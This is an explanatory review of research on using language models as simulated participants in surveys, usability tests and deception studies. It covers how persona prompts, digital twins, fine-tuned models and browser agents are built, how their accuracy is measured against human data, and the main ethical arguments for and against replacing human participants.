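# Can language model agents stand in for human participants in usability and deception research?

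## What it means for a language model to stand in for a participant

A simulated participant is a language model that a researcher has set up to answer or act as a person in a study would. Companies sell simulated participants as "synthetic users" or "synthetic respondents", and academics often call them "silicon samples". Much of their appeal is that they save time and money. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out that a survey of real people can take months and thousands of dollars, while a model can approximate it in minutes for very little money. Whether the approximation is good enough depends on the study and on what one means by good, since a simulation can agree with real data in one respect and be badly wrong in another.

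Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3, a model now many generations old, first-person descriptions of Americans and compared its answers with those of real survey respondents. They called the procedure silicon sampling. It relies on what they called algorithmic fidelity, the ability of a model trained on the writing of many groups to reproduce the attitudes of one of them when given a suitable description. Three more papers from 2022 and 2023 extended the idea. Aher and colleagues repeated classic social science experiments with models as the participants. Horton proposed using models as simulated economic agents, under the name *homo silicus*. Dillion and colleagues suggested that simulated respondents could answer longer questionnaires because they do not tire, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) recount in *This human study did not involve human subjects*.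 Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs later developed a way of estimating purchase intent from simulated consumers, which *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes, and the polling company YouGov (2026) now promotes its own digital twins. The early papers explain where the practice came from but are poor evidence about current models.

### Four kinds of study

A survey puts fixed questions to a sample of people to estimate what a whole population thinks or does. It works only if the sample resembles the population and the people in it try to answer truthfully. Both conditions are hard to meet in practice. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports answers from 5,166 of the 5,602 panel members it approached, all originally selected at random, and a margin of sampling error of 1.6 percentage points. But the response rate is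 3% once Pew counts the people who never joined the panel or dropped out of it. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) describes how some people in online polls that anyone can join make no effort to answer truthfully and only want the reward.

A simulated sample has no people who refuse to take part or rush through the study to collect a gift card. But a margin of sampling error measures the chance variation from picking real people at random, so it doesn't describe the error in simulated answers. Ten thousand simulated answers may all come from one model, and collecting ten thousand more will not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

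A behavioural experiment measures what a change does to people. Suppose a randomly chosen half of the participants see a price of $20, and the other half see the same price beside a crossed-out $40. If more people in the second group buy, the researcher can attribute the difference to the crossed-out price. This difference is the treatment effect. Participants have to react to the version they see, without guessing what the researcher hopes to find. Some experiments also need real stakes. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had people play economic games in which their choices earned them money. A language model doesn't need money, so it has no such stake in its choices. It may also have memorised the published experiment from its training data, which Hullman and colleagues count among the reasons to distrust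 a good match with human results.

In a usability test, a person tries to do something with a product, such as returning a pair of shoes on a shop's website, while a researcher watches where they hesitate, go wrong or give up. The sample can be small and need not represent a country's population, but the participants need to be the sort of people who will use the product, be unfamiliar with it, and have ordinary eyesight, habits and patience. A participant who reads every word on the page and never gets bored will miss the problems the researcher is looking for.

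Deception studies test whether a lie, a scam message or a deceptive design pattern (an interface element that leads users into choices they did not intend) works on people, so the participant must also be capable of falling for it. Usually, this means the participant must not know the study's true purpose, must have something to gain or lose, and must be no more attentive than people are at home. Researchers often conceal the purpose and explain it afterwards, which puts an ethical burden on them and gives them another reason to consider a participant that cannot be harmed.

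### Four ways of making a simulated participant

The easiest way to have a model stand in for a participant is a persona prompt. The researcher describes a person, tells the model to answer as that person, adds a question with its answer options, and records the reply. To get a sample, the researcher repeats this with many descriptions, chosen to match the makeup of the population. Chen and colleagues took their descriptions from real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and gave the model each respondent's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. They asked for a single answer in one prompt and a probability for every option in another.

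The way a researcher asks a model for an answer can change the result completely. Suppose 60% of people who fit a certain description would say yes to a question. A model that estimates this share correctly may still say yes every time it has to pick one answer, because yes is the best guess, so a hundred copies of the persona would all say yes. Asked for probabilities, the same model can reply 60% yes and 40% no. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices of this sort: the model, its temperature (how random its replies are) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the way the prompt presents the answer scale. A researcher has to make all four choices, and the method has no fixed rules for making them.

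A digital twin is a simulated participant built from one real person's earlier answers or interview to predict how that person will respond. Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which followed a fixed script about their life and views and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games and took part in five experiments. The researchers then put the transcript, the survey answers or both into a prompt and instructed a model to imitate the person. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, while an earlier analysis used GPT-4o. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

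The obvious worry is that a twin merely looks up what the person already said. Park and colleagues stripped each prompt of the questions they were about to ask, and dropped 27 survey items that were too close to an interview question. A twin can still look up some answers, which is reasonable. By the researchers' count, participants state the answer to about one survey item in ten during the interview, and state or imply it for about four in ten. One participant, for example, mentioned being on disability for about 17 years, which settles whether that person has a supervisor at work.

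Twins can be built from existing survey data, without interviews. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a Taiwanese election survey in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*. Their prompt for each respondent contained a demographic profile, the respondent's exact answers to 28 questions, 14 other questions whose answers the model had to predict, and the percentage of the whole population that had chosen each option. These percentages give the model a realistic starting point without revealing anything about the individual. Because the model already has them, matching the overall result would not be much of an achievement, which is one reason to look at individual predictions instead.

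Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. The researcher collects a large set of human responses, trains the model further until it predicts them well, and then tests it on responses held out of the training. The difficulty of this test depends heavily on what the researcher holds out. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, and tested it on new people, but its training data included other people's answers to the same questions. Predicting answers to new questions is harder. Hullman and colleagues report that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, was tested on both new participants and entire experiments absent from its training. Fine-tuning does not require data on individuals; the simulator in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) learned from survey data without interviews or individual records. Park and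 colleagues caution that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside its training set.

Persona prompts, twins and fine-tuned models mostly supply answers to questions, whereas a computer-use agent takes actions on a website or in an app. The researcher gives a language model a task, such as "cancel this subscription", and often a persona. Software captures the current page as a screenshot or page code and passes it to the model. The model returns an action, such as clicking a button or typing some text. The software performs the action in a real browser and captures the new page. This loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a step limit. The researcher then has a log of every click, much like the recording of a usability session.

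Whether the model receives a screenshot or page code matters because page code can include text that no visitor sees. It can also lose the visual contrast that many deceptive designs depend on, where one button is large and bright and the other is small and grey.

### Five levels of agreement

An invented example helps show what it would take for simulated data to agree with real data. An online shop tests a countdown timer on its sales page. Eight people visit, four under 40 and four over, and half of each age group see the timer. All eight then rate their trust in the shop from 1 to 5. A simulation also produces a rating for each person.

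| Person | Age group | Page | Real rating | Simulated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 40 | No timer | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Under 40 | No timer | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | Under 40 | Timer | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Under 40 | Timer | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | Over 40 | No timer | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | Over 40 | No timer | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | Over 40 | Timer | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | Over 40 | Timer | 4 | 4 |

The weakest kind of agreement is on the topline, the overall result before anyone splits it by group. Here the real and simulated ratings both average 3, which is enough for a shop that wants only this number.

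Ku and colleagues measure the spread of the answers with a variance ratio, which despite its name divides the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. A value below 1 means that the simulated answers vary too little. In the example, the standard deviations are 1.00 for the simulated answers and 1.22 for the real ones, so the ratio is 0.82. That is fairly close to 1, even though the simulation used only two points of the scale and the real people used all five. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the share of real and simulated participants who choose each option, which catches this sort of failure.

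A simulation can also be tested on how well it reproduces differences between groups. Among real visitors, older people trust the shop more than younger people by 1 point on average, but in the simulation the gap is 2 points. The simulation would still pass if a study scored only the direction of the difference, which is one of the measures in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*. Chen and colleagues use a stricter measure, η², which is the share of all the variation in answers that group membership accounts for. Age accounts for 17% of the variation among the real visitors but 100% among the simulated ones, meaning that all simulated visitors in the same age group give the same answer. Chen and colleagues call the difference between the two figures a stereotyping index, and here it is 0.83, close to the maximum of 1.

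The shop wanted to know the treatment effect, which is how much the timer changes trust. The timer lowers real participants' average trust from 3.5 to 2.5, but it has no effect in the simulation, where both pages average 3. Simulations can also overstate an effect, partly because their answers can vary too little. Researchers commonly report an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If a simulation gets the difference right but has half the true standard deviation, its *d* is twice the true value.

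The most demanding level is predicting each individual's answer. The simulation gets two people out of eight right, persons 1 and 8. Guessing 3 for everyone would do as well. An accuracy figure is close to meaningless without a baseline, which is why Chen and colleagues insist on comparing individual accuracy with a simple non-AI one, such as a table of the most common answer among real people with the same demographics.

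A simulation that got every individual right would also succeed at every other level. But an imperfect one can predict most people well and still make the sample too uniform, as Park and colleagues warn, because its mistakes may all lean towards the same popular answer. Although the five levels run roughly from easy to hard, a researcher still has to check whichever one the study depends on.

### Normalised accuracy

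Even a perfect model of a person would sometimes fail to match their answers, because people do not always answer the same question the same way. Park and colleagues therefore asked the same people the same questions again after two weeks and measured how often they repeated their answers. Normalised accuracy is the rate at which the model matches a person's answers, divided by the rate at which the person matches their own. If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the model matches 68%, its normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80, or 85%.

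A normalised score is easy to misread as the percentage of answers that are correct. The twin in the example scores 85% but gets 32 of every hundred answers wrong. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes the same point about the best-known figure in the field, the 85% that Park and colleagues reported for their earlier interview-based twins, which was also normalised. A similar-looking score may not measure how well a model matches individuals. According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, the purchase-intent method from Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability in ranking product concepts.

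The score also doesn't account for how well one could do without a twin. Suppose that always giving the most popular answer matches 60% of this person's answers, for a normalised accuracy of 75%. The twin has improved on that 60% by 8 of a possible 20 percentage points, or two fifths, which is much less impressive than 85%. These numbers are invented but realistic. In the latest data from Park and colleagues, people repeated 79.5% of their answers, and the most common answer alone matched 59.3%, for a normalised score of about 75%.

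A twin can also score above 100%. If someone is torn on a yes-or-no question and says yes 70% of the time, more or less at random, the chance that two of their answers agree is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. A twin that always says yes will match 70% of the time, and dividing 70% by 58% gives it a score of 121%. Questions on which people waver can therefore inflate a twin's score. Readers can't tell from an average over many questions which ones the twin's points came from, or whether its misses are spread evenly or fall mostly on one group.

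Finally, the score covers only what the researchers measured, which was mostly questionnaire answers. For the economic games, Park and colleagues found that no participant said in the interview how they would play, and that the transcript offered a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. A two-hour interview about someone's life may reveal much more about their opinions than about what they will do when money is at stake.

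## Four positions on replacing human participants

Researchers who accept the same accuracy figures disagree about how to use simulated participants. Some would replace people with them in settings similar to those where they have already matched human results. Others would use them only to pilot a study before people take part. A third group would use them only alongside a human sample that is used to correct their errors. A fourth would not use them as participants at all, partly for reasons that would hold even if their answers were perfect.

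These positions are about uses, and the same researcher can defend more than one. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), Agnew, Bergman and colleagues reviewed sixteen proposals to replace participants with models: thirteen papers and three commercial products. They judged ten to be in favour with few reservations, five mixed and one critical. The promised benefits were faster or larger studies (fourteen proposals), lower costs (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protection of participants from harm (six). The reviewers chose proposals partly for their visibility and left out purely conceptual work, so the counts show what advocates hoped for but are weak evidence of how common each view is. Few academics ask for complete replacement. Companies are bolder, and *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (Nautilus, 2026) quotes one that sells "user research without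 users".

### Replacing people once a model has passed its tests

The case for replacement starts from a procedure that Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Simulating Subjects*, call validate-then-simulate. A researcher collects human answers in one setting, checks that the model's answers match them, and then uses the model alone in related settings. We treat most instruments this way, as when we check a thermometer once and then use it in other rooms without checking it again.

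The bigger attraction of simulation is that it could extend research to cases where human data is difficult or impossible to get. As Hullman and colleagues recount, Kozlowski and Evans suggest that a good match with human data in one setting may justify simulation in such cases. Examples include groups that researchers struggle to recruit, questionnaires too long for most people, attitudes in the past or future, and riskier versions of the Stanford Prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. Kozlowski and Evans still consider it essential to check simulations against human data.

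An early result made replacement look plausible. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sixteen moral scenarios with human ratings, then had it rate 464 more, such as stealing a parking space or saving someone from an oncoming car. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings, and the researchers checked that it had not simply memorised them. Where its ratings differed from people's, the scenarios mostly involved competing intuitions. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

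But these are only averages, and Dillion and colleagues warn that any one model "can act as only a single participant". They think models will probably never fully replace people, and would use them only for particular topics, tasks, stages of research and populations. They would not use them to study the Hadza of Tanzania, for example, because Hadza culture is missing from the training data.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim, that their model Centaur can simulate human behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They tested it on tasks that differed increasingly from the training data: one with its cover story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, a gambling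 task with a third option added to the original two, and logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training. In each test, Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama did.

But predicting people's choices is easier than standing in for them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from all their real choices so far from generating the whole sequence without any real choices. In a game of 100 rounds, seeing someone's first 49 choices helps a model a great deal in predicting the fiftieth, but a simulated participant has only its own earlier choices to go on. The paper reports that Centaur's behaviour differs systematically from people's when it has to generate the whole sequence. Binz and colleagues had run this harder test in three tasks and found a good match. In one of them, Centaur scored an average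 of 54.1 points and people scored 52.8. So a researcher can't assume that success in a few tasks will carry over to the next. Nautilus reports another failure, in which Centaur rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" as morally equivalent to cutting it off "to shave him".

Hullman and colleagues make a more general objection, that even a very accurate model can lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. Suppose that supporters of two parties both give $50 to a charity on average, and a model predicts $52 for one party and $48 for the other. Each prediction is off by only $2, but together they show a $4 difference between the parties that doesn't exist. The predictions are therefore worthless to a researcher studying that difference. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from its labels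 contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

To replace people safely, then, a researcher would have to know that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares, and that the model did not see the study's materials in training. The companies behind the largest models generally don't publish their training data, but a researcher can get around this by using new material. To rule out errors related to the comparison in a new setting, however, the researcher would already need to have the human answers, and so wouldn't need the simulation.

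### Rehearsing a study before people take part

Usability researchers often discover a study's faults while running it, such as confusing instructions or a task that is impossible on the test site. By then, they may have already tested the only older adults they could recruit. *UXAgent* (2025) describes a system meant to catch such faults earlier. The researcher specifies a mix of demographics, and the system generates up to thousands of personas and has an agent act as each one on a real website through a browser. One process chooses actions quickly while another reasons more slowly about the persona's goals. Afterwards, the researcher can replay each session and interview the agent about it.

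The system's creators write that its agents are "not to replace human participants". They want researchers to be "more responsible" to participants by not wasting their time on a broken study. Five usability researchers examined the records of 60 agents on a shopping site and called them "very helpful" for improving the study, although they found the behaviour "not like real humans" because it was so detailed. These five opinions are some evidence of the agents' value, but evidence that studies rehearsed with agents go better would be stronger.

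Experimenters can also use models to rehearse studies. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a researcher suspects that mindfulness exercises make students more willing to study. There are many possible exercises and many ways to measure willingness, and most combinations will show no effect. Trying them all on people would be far too expensive, and small human pilots produce many false alarms. The researcher can instead try them all on a model, then test the most promising few on people. Nautilus mentions exploratory research that cost $2,125 with simulated participants, against an estimated $375,000 with real ones.

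The most popular position is to use models for pilot and exploratory work, partly because people who hope for more also accept it for now. Stanford University (2025) quotes the researcher Jacy Anthis describing an opportunity to add models to "any part of the social science research pipeline". But *Position*, by Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), recommends them at present only for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. Binz and colleagues likewise propose using Centaur to try out experiments before running them, which is much more modest than their description of what it can do.

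Rehearsal is safer than replacement, but some of its mistakes won't be discovered. The human study will probably expose a useless design that the model recommended, but it can't reveal that the model rejected a good one, because that design will never be tested on people.

Using a rehearsal to decide how many people to recruit, as Binz and colleagues suggest, is also risky. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a simulation that doubles the true effect will make a quarter of the necessary sample look sufficient. Hullman and colleagues report that models tend to overstate effects. A rehearsal may be better for ranking designs than for estimating their effects, though how much better is uncertain. Hullman and colleagues propose that laboratories publish their simulated results alongside the results they later get from people.

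The psychologist M.J. Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri worry that simulated participants could narrow the range of behaviour that researchers study. According to an article in Nautilus, they argue that cheap online experiments have already drawn researchers towards behaviour that can be studied on a computer screen, and that simulation could take this further. The article's author once helped to develop a way of tracking people's eyes as they followed spoken instructions and handled real objects. Almost nothing was known then about how speech guides the eyes, so a model would have had no relevant data to learn from. A laboratory that ran only the studies that did well in simulation might never have tried the method.

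### Combining simulated answers with human ones

Rehearsal keeps simulated answers out of the final result. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, would include them as "potentially informative observations", provided that people answer too. The researcher asks both people and the model some of the same questions, estimates the model's error from the differences, and uses that estimate to correct a larger set of simulated answers.

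The advantage is that researchers don't have to trust the model. Hullman, Broska and colleagues explain that with large enough samples, the corrected estimate is sound even when the model is biased. A poor model adds little information, but its errors don't skew the result as they can when the model replaces participants.

So far, the method has not reduced the need for human data by much. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. At best, the combined data was as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Hullman and colleagues themselves ask whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the model's error might be just as happy with the human data alone. They think the extra precision is more likely to be worthwhile when stakes are high and participants are expensive, as in a trial of a health intervention.

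Combining simulated and human answers also gives up the advantage that made replacement attractive, because it still requires human participants. Researchers can't use it to correct simulated answers from people in the nineteenth century, and in a deception study they still have to deceive some participants.

### Refusing to substitute models for people

Agnew and colleagues divide their objections into practical ones, which they grant better technology might remove, and intrinsic ones, which they say it can't. The practical objections are that models make things up, represent minority opinions poorly, and can't provide measurements such as pupil dilation and reaction time. Models also don't reflect social changes that happen after they are trained. A model trained before 2018 would not have predicted how social media users' privacy concerns changed after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke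 in March of that year.

Agnew and colleagues' intrinsic objections concern the values of representation, inclusion and understanding. To explain understanding, they imagine a researcher who asks people to compare two website designs on a scale from one to seven. An alien appears in the laboratory and registers a two. The researcher can't add this to the votes for the first design. A person's two means something because the researcher can imagine being in that person's place, but nobody knows what a two means for an alien. They acknowledge that models, unlike aliens, learn from human writing, but they think a researcher's ability to trade places with a model is still very limited.

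A shop could reply that if the alien's clicks reliably predicted what customers would buy, it could use them without understanding the alien. That seems right for forecasting, so the objection has most force in research that tries to explain why people do things. One of the fallacies in Lin's *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) is treating a match with human answers as an explanation of them. Others include treating a model as the average human and presenting its output as human evidence. Lin rejects only replacement and would still let models complement human participants.

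Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, quoted by Radboud University, go further and warn that research based on AI models will "never be an adequate substitute" for understanding human thought. The political scientist Kevin Munger also objects, writing that the goal of social science cannot be to eliminate humans.

### Deceiving a model instead of a person

Six of the proposals that Agnew and colleagues reviewed argue that simulation protects participants. One recommends it where using people would be "impractical, unethical, or unsafe". Another gives the example of experiments on what to say to someone who is suicidal. For deception research, the argument goes roughly like this:

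- Deceiving people in a study wrongs them, and sometimes harms them.
- Deceiving a simulated participant wrongs and harms nobody.
- The simulation gives the same answer that the study of people would have given.
- Researchers should therefore deceive simulated participants instead of people.

Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* quotes the principle that participants should know enough to make "an understanding and enlightened decision". Any study that conceals its purpose falls short of that, but some deceptions wrong people more than others. A volunteer who meets a fake countdown timer in a test shop, spends no money of their own, and hears the truth ten minutes later has suffered less than most people do in an ordinary afternoon of online shopping. The researcher can also ask volunteers in advance whether they mind not knowing everything until the end. Making a lonely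 person believe that they have lost their savings is much worse, and explaining afterwards may not undo the distress. But if deception is acceptable only when no honest method would work, a sufficiently accurate simulation would make even the countdown timer hard to justify.

One objection to the claim that deceiving a simulation harms nobody is that the model itself might matter. Munger, in *I strongly feel that this is an insult to life itself*, quotes a paper whose writers knew of no law or review-board policy against mistreating simulated agents, and finds the remark chilling. Whether a language model can be wronged is an open question, but if it can, the case for simulation is seriously weakened.

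Whatever the answer to that question, people might still be harmed. Someone who agreed to a two-hour interview about their life has not obviously agreed to let researchers try a hundred scams on their digital twin to find out which one works. The product's users might also be harmed. If a misleading cancellation page wrongly passes a simulated test, thousands of customers may be deceived without having volunteered, and nobody will explain the deception to them afterwards.

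For this reason, Agnew and colleagues seem too generous when they say that models' practical failings do not weaken the argument from protecting participants. A bad simulation exposes no participant to risk, but neither does cancelling the study. Research on deceptive design is also supposed to protect people outside the laboratory, and a false result can leave them worse off than no result.

The remaining problem for the argument is accuracy. Researchers have the strongest reason to simulate a deception when it would be too dangerous to try on people, but in those cases there are no human results to check the simulation against. Dillion and colleagues note that a model has reproduced the Milgram experiment, in which people obeyed orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. But a model may have memorised such a famous result, so reproducing it is poor evidence that a model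 can predict the result of a variation nobody has run. Researchers can check simulations of mild deceptions, but doing so involves deceiving people.

A narrower version of the argument is a good reason to rehearse deception studies on models, but a weak reason to replace human participants with them. A rehearsal can reveal that the instructions are confusing or that the fake shop doesn't work, so that fewer people go through a study that produces no useful results.

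### Speaking for a group without its members

The other moral argument points the opposite way, and does not depend on the simulation being wrong. Drawing on what Agnew and colleagues write about representation and inclusion, it can be put as follows:

- Taking part in research or design gives people some power over the outcome, as well as a chance to supply data.
- A model that answers as members of a group does not give them this power.
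- Depriving people of this power wrongs them, even if the model's answers are accurate.

Participants have some powers. Agnew and colleagues list the rights to withhold data, opt out, express discontent and resist, and add that a participant can report an unethical study to a regulator or a journalist. One objection is that most research offers people very little beyond this. Survey respondents choose between answers someone else wrote, and website visitors often don't know they are part of a test. Agnew and colleagues admit that "participation" is often shallow. Their standard comes from Sherry Arnstein, a writer on public planning who held that real participation redistributes power to people who lack it. This standard describes how research ought to work more than how it usually does. Still, even in a routine usability test, a participant can say that the button is fine but the delivery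 charge is far too high, and the company may then change something it had not thought to ask about.

A few thousand survey respondents stand in for a whole country, and one wheelchair user on a design panel may stand in for many. These people belong to the groups they speak for, and they can change their minds when circumstances change. By contrast, the people whose writing trained a model mostly never agreed to have it answer for them, and they have no way to correct it when it gets them wrong.

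Agnew and colleagues suggest that members of a group could help set a project's agenda, monitor their simulated substitutes, and seek redress when the substitutes misrepresent them. A project that did this would give people power over the outcome even though a model supplied the answers. It would also cost more, because the organisers would have to recruit people and listen to them, which many buyers of simulated participants hope to avoid.

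The claim that accuracy makes no difference is the boldest part of the argument, and it has some merit. A government that could forecast an election perfectly would still have to hold it, because voters are entitled to decide the result. But in product research, whether simulation deprives anyone of a say depends on what would have happened without it. A small charity that can't afford to test its website with anyone might simulate visitors with poor eyesight and enlarge its text as a result. This would take nothing away from real visitors with poor eyesight, and would probably help them.

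Problems may arise a year later if the charity can afford to pay participants but sees no reason to, or if it tells its donors that it has consulted disabled users. Agnew and colleagues are especially concerned about proposals to fix unrepresentative data by simulating racial minorities, women and "vulnerable populations". These groups have long been excluded from research, and simulating them lets researchers fill the gap in the data while continuing to exclude them. Some people may be happy for a model to answer surveys on their behalf, but Agnew and colleagues reasonably reply that someone should ask them.

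The argument is strongest when a study helps decide what gets built or whose complaints count, and the group being replaced has to live with the decision. It is weak when a study only tests whether people can read low-contrast text. Evidence that models misportray some groups makes the wrong of replacing them worse, but the argument does not depend on that evidence.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

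No experiment can settle whether people are entitled to a say, but much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Replacement works only if simulated averages, group differences and treatment effects, whichever the study measures, match human ones and continue to match in settings nobody has checked. Rehearsal can work with larger errors if the model still ranks the better designs near the top. Combining simulated and human answers requires only that the two be related, though a weak relationship saves little money.

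Most of the evidence for replacement comes from surveys and experiments conducted in text, which don't show whether agents use and misuse interfaces as people do. *UXAgent* notes that web agents built to complete tasks tend to take an efficient route to a purchase, whereas human shoppers explore and double back. An agent that doesn't explore may miss a confusing page that a lost customer would find. To stand in for people in a deception study, an agent also has to be fooled about as often as they are.

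Better models might close these gaps. Anthis and colleagues identify five problems that they consider tractable: too little diversity, inaccuracies about particular groups, answers tailored too much to please the user, human-looking answers that come from inhuman mechanisms, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. But a more capable model is not necessarily more humanlike. Nautilus reports work by the language scientists Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen on how long people take to read a sentence. Until about 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word also matched human reading times better. Among later, more powerful models the relationship reversed, apparently because the models don't share people's difficulty holding some sentences in memory.

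In the blog post *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025), Hullman points out that even a researcher whose simulation turns out to be excellent has to collect enough human results to know that it is. If a few dozen people are enough, simulation could make large studies much cheaper. If validation takes nearly as many people as the original study would have needed, there is little point in replacing them or adding simulated answers to theirs, and simulated participants are useful mainly for rehearsing the study.

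## Do simulated survey answers match people's answers, and whose?

In September 2026, Pew Research Center tested whether simulated answers could reproduce its own poll results. It built digital twins of members of its survey panel and compared the twins' answers with the members' own. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, conclude that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The results also changed with the AI model used to simulate the twins. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same study, adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

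Near-universal answers are a particular problem for designers. Suppose 80% of real customers know what a cookie banner is for, but 99% of simulated customers do. The simulation overestimates that share by 19 points. It also includes too few of the customers a designer most needs to hear about, because those who don't know make up one in a hundred simulated customers instead of one in five.

Pew has a stake in whether simulated survey answers match people's. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (2026), Deane writes that real people answer its surveys and that it does not use AI to model public opinion. But its panel of roughly 10,000 randomly selected adults also provides a much better benchmark than most studies of simulated participants have.

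### Toplines

Verasight has published a series of comparisons between simulated and human survey answers since 2025. It sells surveys of real people, so it has even more to lose than Pew if simulated ones work. Its reports are still useful because they cover several methods and give separate errors for the whole sample and for groups within it.

*Synthetic Sampling Report* (Morris, 2025) compared several models with 1,500 American adults on familiar political questions, such as whether they approved of Donald Trump. The average error was 4 percentage points for the best model and 23 for the worst. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump, according to a summary in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), and the models almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did. A 4-point error is not terrible, but researchers can't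 tell whether their model's error is closer to 4 points or 23 unless they also survey people.

The errors grew when Morris asked questions that were unlikely to be in the training data. They were larger still in Morris and Leff's study of coffee drinkers, *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, averaging 19.8 percentage points. The model greatly overestimated how many people drink a lot of coffee and how many buy particular brands, and it inflated the figures for well-known brands. An error that large could make it look as if 30% of customers want a product that only 10% want.

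A model's training data contains thousands of articles about presidential approval and probably none about a company's unreleased product, so a good score on political questions is little evidence that the model can answer the questions most companies want to ask. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* compared the answers of 2,000 adults with those of a matched simulated sample on a wider range of topics. For questions that allowed several answers, Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* plots the options that more than 5% of people but fewer than 1% of simulated respondents ticked. A company that relied on the simulation would hardly know that anyone chose these options.

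One of Verasight's tests uses election results instead of its own surveys as the benchmark. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) compared simulated polls and averages of real ones with the votes cast in 14 Senate races. The real polls did narrowly better, missing the margin between the two parties by 6.4 points, compared with 8.3 for the simulated polls, using a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight. No model could have memorised these results. But 14 races are few, and the real polls weren't very accurate either. The task was also unusually difficult, because pollsters have to guess who will vote and people are bad at predicting their own behaviour, as Dimock (2026) points out in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*.

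Sellers of simulated participants publish better figures. In *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?*, StatSocial claims an average error of 3.3 points for its digital twins, against 5 to 6 points for typical online panels that anyone can join. That average covers only what the company calls core behavioural surveys, on topics such as shopping and sports. Of the 40 or more surveys it checked in total, only 19 had errors below 5 points. The company also scored its twins against published results from Pew, Gallup and others, which may have been in the underlying model's training data.

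### Individual answers

A model can match a survey's overall results without predicting individuals' answers well. To test how well models predict individuals' answers, Chen and colleagues compared four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama 3) with several non-AI baselines. The simplest baseline was a lookup table of the most common answers by demographic group. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries, and tested each model on about a hundred respondents per question.

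On the American questions, the models at best tied with the lookup table. On the international ones, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. Giving the models partial credit for near misses did not close the gap, and neither did scoring the probabilities they assigned instead of their single best guess. Yet the models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well.

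The comparison shows that a persona prompt containing only demographics adds nothing about an individual beyond what the demographics already imply. It doesn't show that a model is useless when no human data exists, because Chen and colleagues built the lookup table from real answers to the same questions, which a researcher with a new question wouldn't have. They limit their conclusions to demographic prompts, and a twin built from a long interview uses much more information about the person.

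### The groups that simulations misrepresent

A simulation can get the overall result nearly right because its errors for different groups offset each other. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026), Morris, Leff and Enns tried four popular industry approaches. In one result, the model pulled every group towards an even split, and the error was 6.6 points overall but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents.

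A simulation can estimate overall support accurately and still be wrong about each party. For example, if two parties are the same size and a proposed law has the support of 90% of one and 10% of the other, overall support is 50%. A simulation that estimates 76% and 22% would put overall support at 49%, only one point off, but it would underestimate support in the first party by 14 points and overestimate it in the second by 12.

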